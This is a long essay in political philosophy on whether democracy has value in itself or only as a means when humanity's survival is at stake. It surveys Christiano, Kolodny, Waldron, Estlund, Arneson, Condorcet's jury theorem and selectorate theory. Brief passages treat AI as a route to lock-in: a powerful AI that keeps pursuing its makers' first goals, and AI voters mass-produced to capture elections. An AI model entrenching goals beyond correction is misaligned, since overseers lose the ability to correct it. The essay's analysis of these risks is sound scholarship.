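# Is democracy valuable in itself, or only as a means, when humanity's long-run survival is at stake?

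## The question and the terms it uses

Political philosophers disagree about why democracy is worth having. Some think people owe one another an equal say in the decisions that bind them all, however those decisions turn out. Others value democracy for what it tends to produce, such as peace, prosperity and governments that people can vote out. The disagreement makes little practical difference in everyday politics, because both camps defend the same elections, but it could matter a great deal when a decision affects whether humanity survives. Philosophers have only recently begun to consider such decisions. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, found almost no political philosophy that engaged with arguments about humanity's very distant future.

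Suppose a government's scientific advisers conclude that a new biotechnology technique has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity in the next ten years. Closing the laboratories that use it would halve that chance, but would also require a steep tax rise and deprive patients of treatments they are waiting for. Voters heavily reject the closures in a referendum, and there is no majority for them in parliament either. An old emergency statute, intended for floods and epidemics, would still let officials close the laboratories. Should they use it?

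People may answer no for different reasons. Some think the officials have no right to overrule a vote, however good their science. Others don't particularly revere votes but distrust officials who announce emergencies. People who answer yes also differ. Some think the override is a real wrong that the danger outweighs, while others see nothing wrong with it.

### Democracy, value and legitimacy

In its minimal sense, democracy is a system in which citizens have an equal say in collective decisions through equal and universal suffrage. Porter and Gibbons use the word in roughly this way in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. Citizens can have an equal say without a referendum on every decision. Elected representatives often pass unpopular measures, and voters can punish them for it afterwards. In the invented case, the officials would bypass parliament as well as the voters, so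 the choice is undemocratic even on the minimal definition.

Fuller definitions of democracy require more than a fair count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Democracy* describes a range from one person, one vote in competitive elections to substantive equality in the deliberation and coalition-building that come before the vote. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts the separation of powers among democratic institutions, alongside elections. Many people also include individual rights. Before calling the referendum's result democratic, someone with a fuller definition would want to know, for instance, whether voters heard the advisers' evidence and whether the patients and the researchers got a hearing.

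The minimal definition also excludes epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge or competence, and lottocracy, in which citizens are chosen to rule by lot instead of by election. Both give up equal suffrage, even though every citizen in a lottocracy may have the same chance of selection. The definition does not settle whether democracy is good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can call a procedure democratic and still think it the wrong procedure for some purpose.

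Something has terminal value if people value it for its own sake. Philosophers also call this final, intrinsic or non-instrumental value. Something has instrumental value because of what it brings about. A painkiller has only instrumental value, while good health plausibly has both kinds. For democracy, the distinction is between features of the procedure itself, such as its fairness, and its results compared with those of other ways of deciding.

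Instrumentalism about democracy is the view that democracy is justified only by producing better results than the alternatives. Someone can therefore think democracy has good effects without being an instrumentalist. Pure proceduralists, who ignore results altogether, are rare, according to Schmidt and Barrett. The main disagreement is between people who count only results and people who also count something else. The line between these groups is slightly blurred, because "results" can include effects on the citizens themselves. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that taking part in government made people more active and independent, and an instrumentalist can count that as a good effect.

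Legitimacy is the standing that makes it permissible for a body to rule, and it is separate from the quality of that body's decisions. The advisers could be right about the biology and the officials could still lack the standing to act on it. Philosophers use weaker and stronger versions of legitimacy. On the weakest, a legitimate government does no wrong in enforcing its rules, so the police may keep researchers out of the laboratory. A stronger version adds that the researchers have a duty to stay away. On the strongest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the core of the concept, they owe that duty to the state, which has a right to their obedience. Someone can also think democracy is the best system available without thinking that citizens must obey everything a majority decides.

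### Existential risk, lock-in and longtermism

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) applies the term to risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest example. Ord also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and the survival of civilisation in a terrible form that nobody could escape. A new dark age, however dreadful, would not count if humanity could eventually recover.

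Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so officials who suspend democracy to prevent one such catastrophe may raise the odds of another. If only extinction counted, the dispute would be about weighing survival against democratic procedure. Porter and Gibbons, adapting the political philosopher John Rawls, define an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise a sense of justice and a conception of the good life. Universal and permanent oppression would do that even if it killed no one.

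Lock-in is a state in which nobody can any longer change particular rulers, values or institutions. Schmidt and Barrett describe two ways it might happen. AI surveillance combined with longer lifespans might let a dictator hold power for a very long time, or a very powerful AI might keep pursuing whatever goals its makers first gave it. Goldstein and Salib are more sceptical, noting that one well-known account of lock-in assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. Lock-in could also arise without tyranny if a generation fixed in place a constitution it sincerely admired and so deprived its descendants of any chance to correct it.

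Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority; a stronger version holds that it is the most important one. The usual argument is that people in the distant future matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that present choices can sometimes predictably make their future better or worse. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the expected number of future people is a hundred trillion if humanity stays on Earth.

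In the invented case, halving a one-in-a-thousand risk removes one chance in two thousand. With about eight billion people alive, that saves four million lives in expectation. Counting a hundred trillion future people adds another fifty billion. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating such population estimates very cautiously, and some philosophers deny that anything is lost when people never come into existence. But the figure of four million does not depend on longtermism, so someone who cares only about people now living can still take existential risk very seriously.

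### Value, weight and results

Arguments about the officials' choice often conflate three questions: whether democracy has terminal value, how much that value weighs against other things, and whether democracy produces worse results than the alternatives when humanity's survival is at risk. The third is at least mostly a question of fact.

Some notation helps to keep them apart. Let *V* stand for the worth of abiding by the vote, leaving its effects aside, and let *G* stand for the expected gain in results from overriding it. A person who weighs both on one scale favours the override when *G* is greater than *V*. To say that democracy has terminal value is to say that *V* is above zero, which leaves its size entirely open. An instrumentalist sets *V* at zero and looks only at *G*. And *G* can be negative, since it has to include the chance that the advisers have made a mistake, the unrest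 that might follow, and whatever later governments do with the precedent. (Some philosophers would refuse the exercise, because they regard an equal say as a constraint on what officials may do and not as a quantity to trade.)

So someone can believe that democracy has terminal value and still accept an exception. A minister might think that overriding the referendum would wrong every citizen who voted in it, yet sign the order because she judges the danger to be greater than the wrong. The philosopher John Halstead, whose argument Schmidt and Barrett summarise, thinks that nearly all major theories of democracy commit their holders to her conclusion once the stakes are high enough.

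Her colleague attaches no terminal value to democracy and cares only about results, yet he would never sign. He believes that governments with a power to set votes aside would use it far too often, and that a false emergency looks much like a real one to the people inside it. He compares whole policies instead of single decisions, and he concludes that a flat prohibition does best over time, even though it will sometimes forbid an override that would have done good. His position is consistent, but it rests on a large empirical claim. Because the prohibition could lead to extinction, the damage from misused power must also be very great for the prohibition to be the better policy.

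Porter and Gibbons, for example, keep the questions separate. They argue only that it is doubtful whether democracy always minimises existential risk. They consider this doubt a significant reason against treating democracy as a requirement of justice, but leave open whether other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, outweigh it.

### Two senses of compromise

People who call democracy a compromise can mean two things. The first is that voting is a second-best substitute for knowing the right answer. If everyone knew which policy was best, there would be little left to vote on. Since nobody does, people settle for a procedure for dealing with mistakes. In Goldstein and Salib's version of this view, voters don't need to be able to pick the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and vote the government out.

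Or they may mean a bargain between people with different aims. Even if every voter in the referendum accepted the advisers' estimate, some would still rather have the treatments. Others would refuse to sacrifice living patients for people who do not yet exist, and others would find any avoidable risk of extinction intolerable. Better biological evidence would not settle this disagreement. In a bargain, each side gives up the chance of getting its way entirely, on condition that the others do the same.

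A bargain of this kind can rest on fairness or on prudence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who insists on their own plan for a shared life is in effect claiming to be dictator over it, and that an equal say is a fair compromise among these rival claims. The argument from prudence is that a bargain avoids the losses from fighting. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John 2025) raises this argument about artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. If many people each tried to make such a system serve their own values, the paper argues, they would end up racing one another to build it.

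The difference matters because different developments would undermine each kind of compromise. A compromise that substitutes for knowledge is no longer needed if somebody turns out to know the answer and can show it. A bargain would still be needed, because the parties want different things. But if they keep to it only out of prudence, it may not last once one party is strong enough to ignore the rest.

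### Features of an existential bottleneck

An existential bottleneck is a period in which a few decisions largely settle whether humanity has a long and good future. Ord believes humanity is in one now and that, over the next few centuries, it will either act decisively to protect its potential or, in all likelihood, lose it for good. Others dispute this, and not every existential risk creates a bottleneck. Porter and Gibbons observe that an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction may not arrive for several million years, which leaves time for many elections. When a bottleneck does occur, four of its features strain ordinary democratic procedures.

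**Irreversibility.** Democracies normally learn by trial and error. If voters dislike the results of a policy, the next government can repeal it. Goldstein and Salib note that the losing side accepts defeat because it expects another chance to win. Existential catastrophes allow no second chances, in Ord's phrase, so a society has to rely on foresight. Irreversibility also limits the evidence about political systems, because nobody can wait until after an existential catastrophe to find out which form of government handled it best.

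**Speed.** On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to force it to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun. As Ord tells the story, Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. Their consent would have been enough on any of the three other submarines in the group, but B-59 also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Three officers made a choice that could have led to nuclear war without authorisation from Moscow, let alone from any electorate, partly because they were in a hurry and partly because they had no way to consult anyone. The invented case is very different because it spans ten years.

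**Technical difficulty.** Porter and Gibbons say that a voter needs some grasp of computer science and decision theory to judge the danger from an AI system with the wrong goals. The probabilities are also hard to work with. Porter and Gibbons cite odds of one in a billion for an existentially catastrophic stellar explosion in the next century, while Ord puts all existential risks together over the same period at about one in six. Schmidt and Barrett add that the problems may be so hard that experts are not much better at them than anyone else, which would make the difficulty a weaker reason for handing the decision to experts.

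**The absence of future people.** The people with the most at stake in a bottleneck may not exist yet. They cannot vote or lobby, and politicians who want to win the next election have little to gain from them. Whether their absence is a democratic defect depends on who ought to have a say. One principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, which seems to cover future people, while another includes everyone the decision binds. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments do not rule future people, who can repeal the laws they inherit, but this argument is hard to apply to extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Gregory and Maheshwari point out that present-day representatives of future people would need some protection from current majorities, who could otherwise abolish their offices when they became inconvenient.

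## The view that democracy is valuable in itself

Suppose a voter in the invented case wanted the laboratories closed and lost the referendum. She now has to live with a danger she thinks her country should have reduced. An instrumentalist can tell her that votes usually turn out well, but that won't help much if she has good evidence that this one turned out badly. People who think democracy is valuable in itself believe she also has a reason to respect the decision because of how she and her fellow citizens made it.

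One traditional explanation of that claim is that democracy is self-government. Everyone's life depends heavily on shared laws and institutions, so people can only govern their own lives if they have an equal voice in shaping those institutions. On this view, a people may make bad decisions about its own affairs, much as a person may ruin his own finances. But the woman who was outvoted is not governing herself in any obvious sense, because other people imposed their choice on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument therefore seems to require unanimity, which is almost never achieved in politics. The argument also applies poorly to extinction, since a right to make mistakes in one's own affairs hardly covers mistakes that would kill foreigners who had no vote.

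Like many recent defenders of the view that democracy is valuable in itself, Niko Kolodny (2014) starts from equality. In *Rule Over None II*, he rejects two other justifications of democracy: that it lets people govern themselves and that it gives them what they want.

### Equality that citizens can see

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality*, builds his defence on a principle he calls public equality: laws and policies must treat people as equals in ways that those people can see. The argument goes roughly like this:

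1. Justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally.
2. People disagree about what this requires, and everyone is fallible and biased in judging their own and other people's interests.
3. Everyone has a fundamental interest in seeing that society treats them as an equal, and in having others respect their judgment when people disagree.
4. Where people disagree about law and policy, only an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see.
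5. Justice therefore requires democracy.

The third premise excludes rule by benevolent experts. Even if a panel of administrators gave everyone's interests equal weight, a farmer who disliked their decisions could not check that they had. He would have to trust people who may understand farming poorly and who may favour their own class without noticing. In a democracy, he can at least check that he and everyone else have one vote each.

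Christiano (2011) argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that democracy is intrinsically valuable because it "just is a realization of public equality", rather than a cause of it. He considers this value conditional and compares it with pleasure, which people usually value for its own sake, although a sadist's pleasure may have no value. In his view, if an assembly knowingly and clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, its decision no longer expresses anyone's equality, and citizens have no duty to obey it.

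The political theorist Corey Brettschneider objected that if democracy has intrinsic value, a democratic vote should always count for something, even when other considerations outweigh it. Christiano replied with the case of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried weight, this one should stand because the injury is so limited, yet it seems obvious that a court could rightly strike it down. Christiano concluded that the violation removes the decision's authority entirely, rather than outweighing it.

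Under his theory, whether a catastrophic vote has authority depends on the kind of catastrophe. A vote to abolish elections permanently would violate public equality, so nobody would have to respect it. The referendum on the laboratories, however, takes away no one's rights and exposes every citizen to the same danger. It therefore keeps its authority, and the officials would have to argue that the danger outweighs that authority.

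Christiano's view allows that argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which he co-wrote, discusses a democratic decision to fight an unjust war. Citizens owe it to one another to obey, but they may also have a duty to oppose the war because it wrongs other people, and that duty can outweigh the first if the injustice is serious enough. So equality is not absolute for him, but it is still very weighty, since the article gives the duty to treat fellow citizens publicly as equals "some pre-eminence" in normal circumstances.

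Oddly, this implies that disenfranchising one person for one election destroys a decision's authority, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody only counts against obeying it. Christiano could answer that disenfranchisement removes the reason to obey the assembly, whereas the risk leaves that reason in place but provides a competing reason to disobey.

Christiano's theory also gives some reason to doubt that a national referendum should settle the matter. He thinks democracy is especially suitable when people have roughly equal stakes in a decision, as citizens who share courts, schools and public services often do. But people in every other country have an equal stake in avoiding extinction too. Christiano says his principles extend to the global level only with caution and much more empirical knowledge, so he does not conclude that the world should vote. Still, the referendum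 realised equality only among the citizens of one country, who were risking everyone's lives.

### Having no superior

Kolodny does not start from a duty to advance interests equally. He starts from a complaint that people have against being someone else's inferior, which they could have even if they were prosperous and comfortable. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each person has a claim not to stand below another in a social hierarchy.
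2. Someone stands below another if that other person has greater power or authority, or enjoys greater unmerited regard, and nothing tempers the difference.
3. Political decisions direct the use of force, and whoever controls force can usually determine who has other kinds of power.
4. A person with more opportunity than others to influence political decisions therefore ranks above them, unless something tempers the difference.
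5. To avoid such a hierarchy, people need equal opportunity for political influence, which only democracy provides.

Kolodny (2025) understands hierarchy broadly in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*. For example, a member of a lower caste may have no single master but still have superiors, because members of the higher caste have more power over other people than he does. Similarly, a state might announce harsher penalties for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, even though both penalties deter equally well. Nobody is less safe as a result, but the state has ranked its citizens, and those it ranks lower have a complaint.

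Elected politicians are an obvious difficulty, since they have far more power than the people who elect them. Kolodny answers that democratic representatives try to carry out the people's will, which comes from a process that gives everyone equal opportunity for influence. He allows representatives to follow the platform on which they won, or to act on a sound prediction of what voters will want at the next election. They can also try to change voters' minds by rational argument, but in his view they are no longer acting democratically if they press on after the argument has plainly failed.

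The officials in the hypothetical case are in that position, even if they argue that the emergency statute expresses the people's will because an elected parliament passed it. The statute was intended for floods and epidemics, so it is weak evidence of what people want when they have just voted the other way.

Kolodny's view allows that the officials may be right to close the laboratories. He writes that a policy that defies the people's will might be "the substantively correct decision" and even the one that representatives should pursue "on balance", though it would not be democratic. Equality is therefore one reason among others for him, but he doesn't say in this passage how much weight he gives it. So a minister could consistently sign the order and believe she has wronged every voter. She would owe her explanation to individual citizens rather than to the electorate in the abstract,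 because Kolodny holds that any complaint against a social structure must belong to some individual.

### Respect and self-respect

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron puts less emphasis on rank and more on opinions. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he says people need politics when they have to act together but disagree in good faith about what to do. He argues that each person's considered view deserves respect even when others think it is wrong, and that majority voting gives each view as much weight as possible without giving another view less. He concludes that majority voting is a respectful way to settle a disagreement, and that anyone who overrules the vote to get a better answer is treating their own opinion as special. The woman who lost the referendum can still think the majority was wrong, but her opinion counted as much as anyone else's.

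But people also disagree about whether to vote and which voting system to use. If they have to settle that by another vote, they may disagree about that vote too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of an infinite regress. Other ways of making decisions have this problem too. Waldron points out that judges who strike down a law by five votes to four are also using majority rule, only with fewer voters. A panel of scientific advisers would need some rule for settling its own disagreements.

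Waldron does not treat equal respect as absolute. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he considers reasons about outcomes as well as reasons about procedure. He sides with legislatures partly because he finds the reasons about outcomes inconclusive, and he limits his argument to societies with working democratic institutions and a general commitment to rights. On this view, procedure matters a great deal, but conclusive evidence about outcomes could presumably matter more.

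His argument seems strongest when the disagreement is about values. In the referendum, some voters would rather have the treatments even if the advisers' estimate is right, and it is hard to see what would entitle the officials to dismiss them. Other voters may reject the estimate itself. They could be factually wrong, and it is less clear that respecting them requires giving their mistake equal weight in a decision that endangers everyone.

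In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls connects political equality with self-respect. He asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. He assumes they would want secure self-respect (a sense of their own worth and confidence in their plans) because without it little seems worth doing. He argues that in a just society self-respect rests on a public guarantee of equal citizenship, not on income. A law giving some people fewer votes would publicly mark them as lesser citizens. The people choosing would therefore insist on equal political liberties, even if giving them up would make them wealthier.

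It is unclear whether this argument gives democracy terminal or instrumental value. If votes matter because of their effect on citizens' self-respect, an instrumentalist could accept much of what Rawls says. One difference is that, for Rawls, the public status of having a vote itself supports self-respect. A government could not replace that status with a drug that made people feel respected, because they would be wrong about their standing.

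Rawls gives equal liberty priority over economic gains, but he allows restrictions that protect liberty itself. Anyone who ends up with less than an equal share must be able to accept the arrangement. He illustrates this with passengers on a ship, who let the captain steer because he knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. To the extent that government resembles this, Rawls concedes, even extra votes for wiser citizens could be just. He does not think the resemblance is complete, and he thinks self-government has value beyond its usefulness. But extinction brings politics closer to the ship, because nearly everybody wants to survive. Extinction would also end every liberty, so a Rawlsian can consider restrictions to prevent it that would be out of the question for the sake of economic growth. (Porter and Gibbons also argue from within his framework.)

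### Expertise and the right to rule

If only equality mattered, citizens could settle everything by tossing a coin, since this would give them all the same lack of influence and make nobody their superior. Most people would still think it a ridiculous way to decide about the laboratories, because they expect a political procedure to respond to evidence and reasons. But if that matters, an epistocracy might do better. The philosopher David Estlund argues that defenders of democracy have to face this challenge and cannot dismiss it just by saying that democracy's value has nothing to do with results.

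Estlund himself responds that expertise is different from authority. A surgeon may know far better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but she may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. Inferring that someone should rule because they know best is what he calls the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

The case for rule by experts is that political questions have better and worse answers, that some people know those answers better than others, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund rejects only the last claim. His objection is about legitimacy, so it does not depend on voters being wise or experts being frauds. Even if the advisers were the best biologists in the world and their estimate were perfectly accurate, they would need something other than accuracy to justify ruling people who disagree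 with them.

Estlund says that this justification must meet an acceptability requirement, and he uses the requirement to argue against epistocracy:

1. Nobody has legitimate authority over others unless there is a justification for it that all reasonable citizens can accept.
2. Reasonable citizens can reject any particular account of who is wise enough to rule.
3. So the superior wisdom of some group cannot give it authority, even if the group really is wiser.

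He supports the second premise with what he calls the demographic objection. Any test of political competence, such as a university degree, will probably select people who resemble one another in class or background and who share biases that nobody has yet noticed. A citizen can object without proving that these biases exist, as long as a reasonable person could suspect them.

In Estlund's theory, the authority of a vote depends partly on competence, so equality is not absolute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks democratic procedures have authority because they do better than a random choice and are the most reliable procedures that all reasonable citizens can accept. A single disastrous vote does not destroy that authority. Estlund compares democracy with a jury system, whose verdicts can bind people even when a careful jury gets one wrong. But in *Democratic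 Authority* (2008) he says a political system should help people avoid disasters such as war, famine and epidemic. If democracies did no better than chance with such dangers, they would lose their claim to obedience.

The acceptability requirement allows some expert power. Reasonable citizens could accept a narrow, revocable power for specialists to close a laboratory after a leak and still reject rule by biologists. But it is hard to decide who counts as reasonable. If almost everyone counts, few arrangements will be acceptable to all of them. But if people who dispute a sound scientific estimate don't count, officials could dismiss the voters who defeated them as unreasonable.

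### The objections of Arneson and Wall

Richard Arneson (2004) opens *Democracy is not intrinsically just* with a line from Brecht's *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that "things belong to people who are good for them", and he holds political power to a similar standard. Voters help to make rules that the state will force on other people, and Arneson argues that a person may exercise power over others only to protect those others' interests or rights. So nobody has a claim to a share of political power unless that distribution of power produces good decisions. In the invented case, anyone who votes to keep the laboratories open helps to impose a risk of death on neighbours who voted against it, and it is not obvious that a right to an equal say could include a right to do that.

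Christiano can accept the principle about power and deny that it leads to instrumentalism. If people have a fundamental interest in others' respect for their judgment, then equal votes themselves protect the people who must live under the rules. This is a good reply, but it bases the value of an equal say on people's interests, so that value has to be weighed against their other interests, including the interest in staying alive.

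Kolodny's theory suggests a different reply, because he objects to hierarchy and not to power as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that one voter's chance of deciding a United States presidential election is about one in 100 million. A voter with so little power, and no more than anyone else has, does not rank above anyone. An official who overrides the vote has far more power, so Arneson's demand for a justification applies most strongly to her. Arneson could agree and say that saving lives is a good justification. He could add that a majority acting together has great power over the minority, even if none of its members does.

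Arneson also denies that people are equal in the respects that matter for politics. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a simplified summary of his chapter, explains that people differ greatly in political skill and in how hard they try to work out what justice demands. On his view, given those differences, the only reason to give everyone a say is that it does some good, for example by stopping corrupt elites from abusing their power. Christiano could reply from his second premise that citizens disagree about who has good judgment and are biased about that too. Estlund would add that even a correct ranking of citizens by judgment would not show that those at the top may rule the rest.

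Steven Wall argues by elimination. He examines the non-instrumental values that philosophers most often use to justify democracy and tries to show that none of them does, which would leave good results as the only justification. This works only if he has considered every plausible non-instrumental value. He published the argument in 2007, seven years before *Rule Over None II*, so it could not have addressed Kolodny's version of social equality, though some of the same objections may apply. Even if every non-instrumental argument failed, the instrumental ones would still have to succeed on their own.

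Instrumentalists deny that equal respect requires equal votes. People already accept large inequalities of power without feeling insulted, such as judges' power to imprison their fellow citizens and central bankers' power to make everyone's mortgage more expensive. *Power and Equality* argues that equal status only requires a society to justify unequal power in ways that are compatible with people's basic moral equality. A law giving extra votes to the nobility would fail that test, but a law giving a safety board the final say on dangerous pathogens might not.

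Defenders of equal votes can reply that judges and central bankers hold their powers under laws that equal citizens can change. The same would be true of the safety board if parliament had set it up and could abolish it, but it is not true of officials who overrule both parliament and a referendum. Christiano could also say that people must be able to see that any justification for unequal votes treats them as equals, and that those with fewer votes would have to take this on trust from those with more.

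Neither reply shows that unequal votes are an insult in every possible society. Friends usually do want equal power over what they do together, and would feel something was wrong if one of them always had the final say. But *Power and Equality* doubts whether the ideals of friendship apply to millions of strangers. Even if they do, the value of democracy would depend much more on how citizens feel about one another. The officials might then do less wrong by overriding a vote in a country whose citizens already despised each other.

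## The view that democracy is the best available means

An instrumentalist can dislike social hierarchy as much as Kolodny does. She can treat it as one of the bad results a political system may have and ask which system produces the least of it, which may not be democracy. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, describes a society much like Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, in which a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics. Catholics can vote, speak and organise, but the society is still rigidly hierarchical. Arneson thinks that a ruler who stood far above everybody, but kept everybody else on equal terms, could in some circumstances come closer to social equality. Kolodny could reply that everyone would then have a superior they could never remove, but Arneson would count that as one more bad result to weigh against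 the others.

### What instrumentalists claim

Instrumentalism, as Arneson states it, is the view that a society should have whichever system of government would bring about the best consequences in its circumstances, judged by impartial moral principles. Those principles might concern well-being, rights or the distribution of wealth, so two instrumentalists can disagree about what a good result is, but they agree that systems should be judged only by comparing their results. Arneson points out that if every available system would make people miserable, the right one is whichever would make them slightly less miserable than the others, even if it is a dictatorship.

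Instrumentalists compare political systems over time, not single decisions, so they can think the referendum on the laboratories was a terrible decision and still think the country should be a democracy. Arneson applies the same comparison to legitimacy in *Defending the purely instrumental account*.

But her support depends on evidence, which is fairly good now but could change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research finding that democracy promotes economic growth, and that African Americans obtained far more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. Well-functioning democracies also tend to protect fair trials and free expression. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. He thought this was because politicians who face elections and newspapers have to respond to hungry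 people. For some of these correlations, the causation may partly run the other way, since rich and peaceful countries may find it easier to stay democratic.

All this evidence comes from societies in which governments needed human workers and soldiers, and in which nobody could leave the planet. To judge whether democracy would still do best in a very different world, an instrumentalist has to know why it has done well so far. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib ask whether each of five standard explanations of democracy's good results would still hold after advanced AI, explosive industrial growth and the settlement of space.

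### Pooling knowledge

The best-known argument that voters know more together than separately comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that:

1. each voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half;
2. voters choose the option they believe is correct;
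3. one voter's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is right.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches certainty.

Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of being right. With three voters, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 17%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41%. So the majority is right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. With 101 voters, the chance that the majority is right rises to about 84%, and with 1,001 voters it is above 99.9%.

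If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. Condorcet's jury theorem therefore doesn't support democracy on questions where most people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, which could easily include the size of an unfamiliar biological risk.

The third assumption, independence, is also hard to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it doesn't make their errors independent, because they have often seen the same evidence. Suppose everyone reads the same news, which is reliable three times out of four. When it is reliable, each voter has a 60% chance of being right, and when it is misleading, only 40%. Each voter is right 55% of the time overall. But a majority of 101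 such voters is right only about 74% of the time, instead of the 84% it would be if their errors were independent. No electorate, however large, can do better than 75%, because when the news is misleading, the majority of a large electorate is almost always wrong. The voters in the referendum were in this position, since they all depended on the same advisers' estimate and much the same reporting of it.

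The encyclopedia article rejects as untenable the claim that crowds are nearly infallible. It defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones, provided that circumstances that make voters reliable are at least as common as those that make them unreliable to the same degree. Democrats may welcome this, because if Condorcet's assumptions held, the woman who lost the referendum would have to conclude that she had been wrong about the laboratories, and there would be little point in having an opposition.

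The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies on a different mechanism in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that a large and varied group solves problems better than a few very able people, because able people tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. She draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), who proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group will outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. In their model, each person improves a proposed solution until they run out of ideas, then hands it to someone who approaches the problem differently.

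The main criticism is that those conditions almost guarantee the result. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) pointed out in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page assume that whenever a solution can be improved, someone in the population can improve it. A large enough random group will include all these people, so it never gets stuck. The expert group is drawn from such a large pool that it consists of copies of the single best problem-solver, who all get stuck at the same point. The experts lose because they are identical, unlike real experts. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to Landemore's argument.

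The model also assumes that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better. This may be true of engineers repairing a bridge, but not of voters who disagree about how to weigh patients' treatments against a small risk of extinction. Even if diversity does beat ability, a government could get that diversity by appointing a varied panel, without giving everyone an equal vote.

Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, observes that defenders of the public's wisdom have relied largely on analogies and formal results, while their critics have extensive data on how little voters know. The philosopher John Dewey offered a more modest version of the argument, which may be stronger. He thought that experts might know how to solve a problem but needed ordinary people to tell them where the problems were. This is a good reason to consult everybody about bad housing or rude officials, but a weaker reason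 to consult them about a danger that nobody has yet experienced.

Goldstein and Salib concede that the argument from pooled knowledge gets weaker, because they expect future technology to make individual predictions so accurate that counting votes will add less. They spend only a few sentences on this, and the concession may be larger than they suggest. If only a few people or companies have the accurate predictions, the argument becomes a reason to give them more power. And if everyone consults the same few AI systems, voters could become much more accurate on average, but their mistakes could also become much more closely correlated.

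### Public goods and the size of a leader's coalition

Democracy might also work well because of the incentives it gives leaders. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. In a democracy with majority rule, this is about half the voters, while a dictator may need only some generals and party officials.

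Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, which benefit everybody. Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend in a country of a million adults, and could build flood defences worth $300 to each of them. A dictator with 1,000 essential supporters could instead give each one $100,000, which is worth far more to them than the flood defences. A democratic leader who needs 500,001 votes could give each supporter only about $200, so even a leader no kinder than the dictator would win more support by building the flood defences.

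The ratio between the two groups also matters. If a dictator needs only a few supporters and could draw them from a large population, each one is easy to replace and will settle for less, which leaves even more money for the dictator.

The theory explains why democracies tend to build roads and schools. It gives less reason to expect them to close the laboratories, even though a lower risk of extinction is clearly a public good. Leaders have reason to supply the public goods that their coalition values, and most voters in the referendum valued the treatments more than the lower risk. Foreigners and future people would also benefit from the closures, but they are not in the winning coalition.

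Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why a democratic leader's incentive to provide public goods would weaken in the far future. They mention the worry that voters may want different public goods, but answer that public goods will still be the cheapest way for a leader with a large coalition to keep power. That answer depends on there being goods that most of the coalition can share. A flood barrier on one planet does nothing for voters on another. If a civilisation spread over many planets, a leader might do better by favouring just over half of them at the expense of the rest, and the theory would then predict something closer to bribery than to the provision of public goods.

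Later in the paper, they describe a much more serious threat to the mechanism. Human voters are slow and expensive to produce, and parents have little control over how their children vote, whereas AI systems are cheap to produce and their makers can adjust their preferences. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters and buy elections. A leader would then need to please only a few owners of computers, so the winning coalition would shrink to the size of a dictator's, even though the selectorate had grown enormously.

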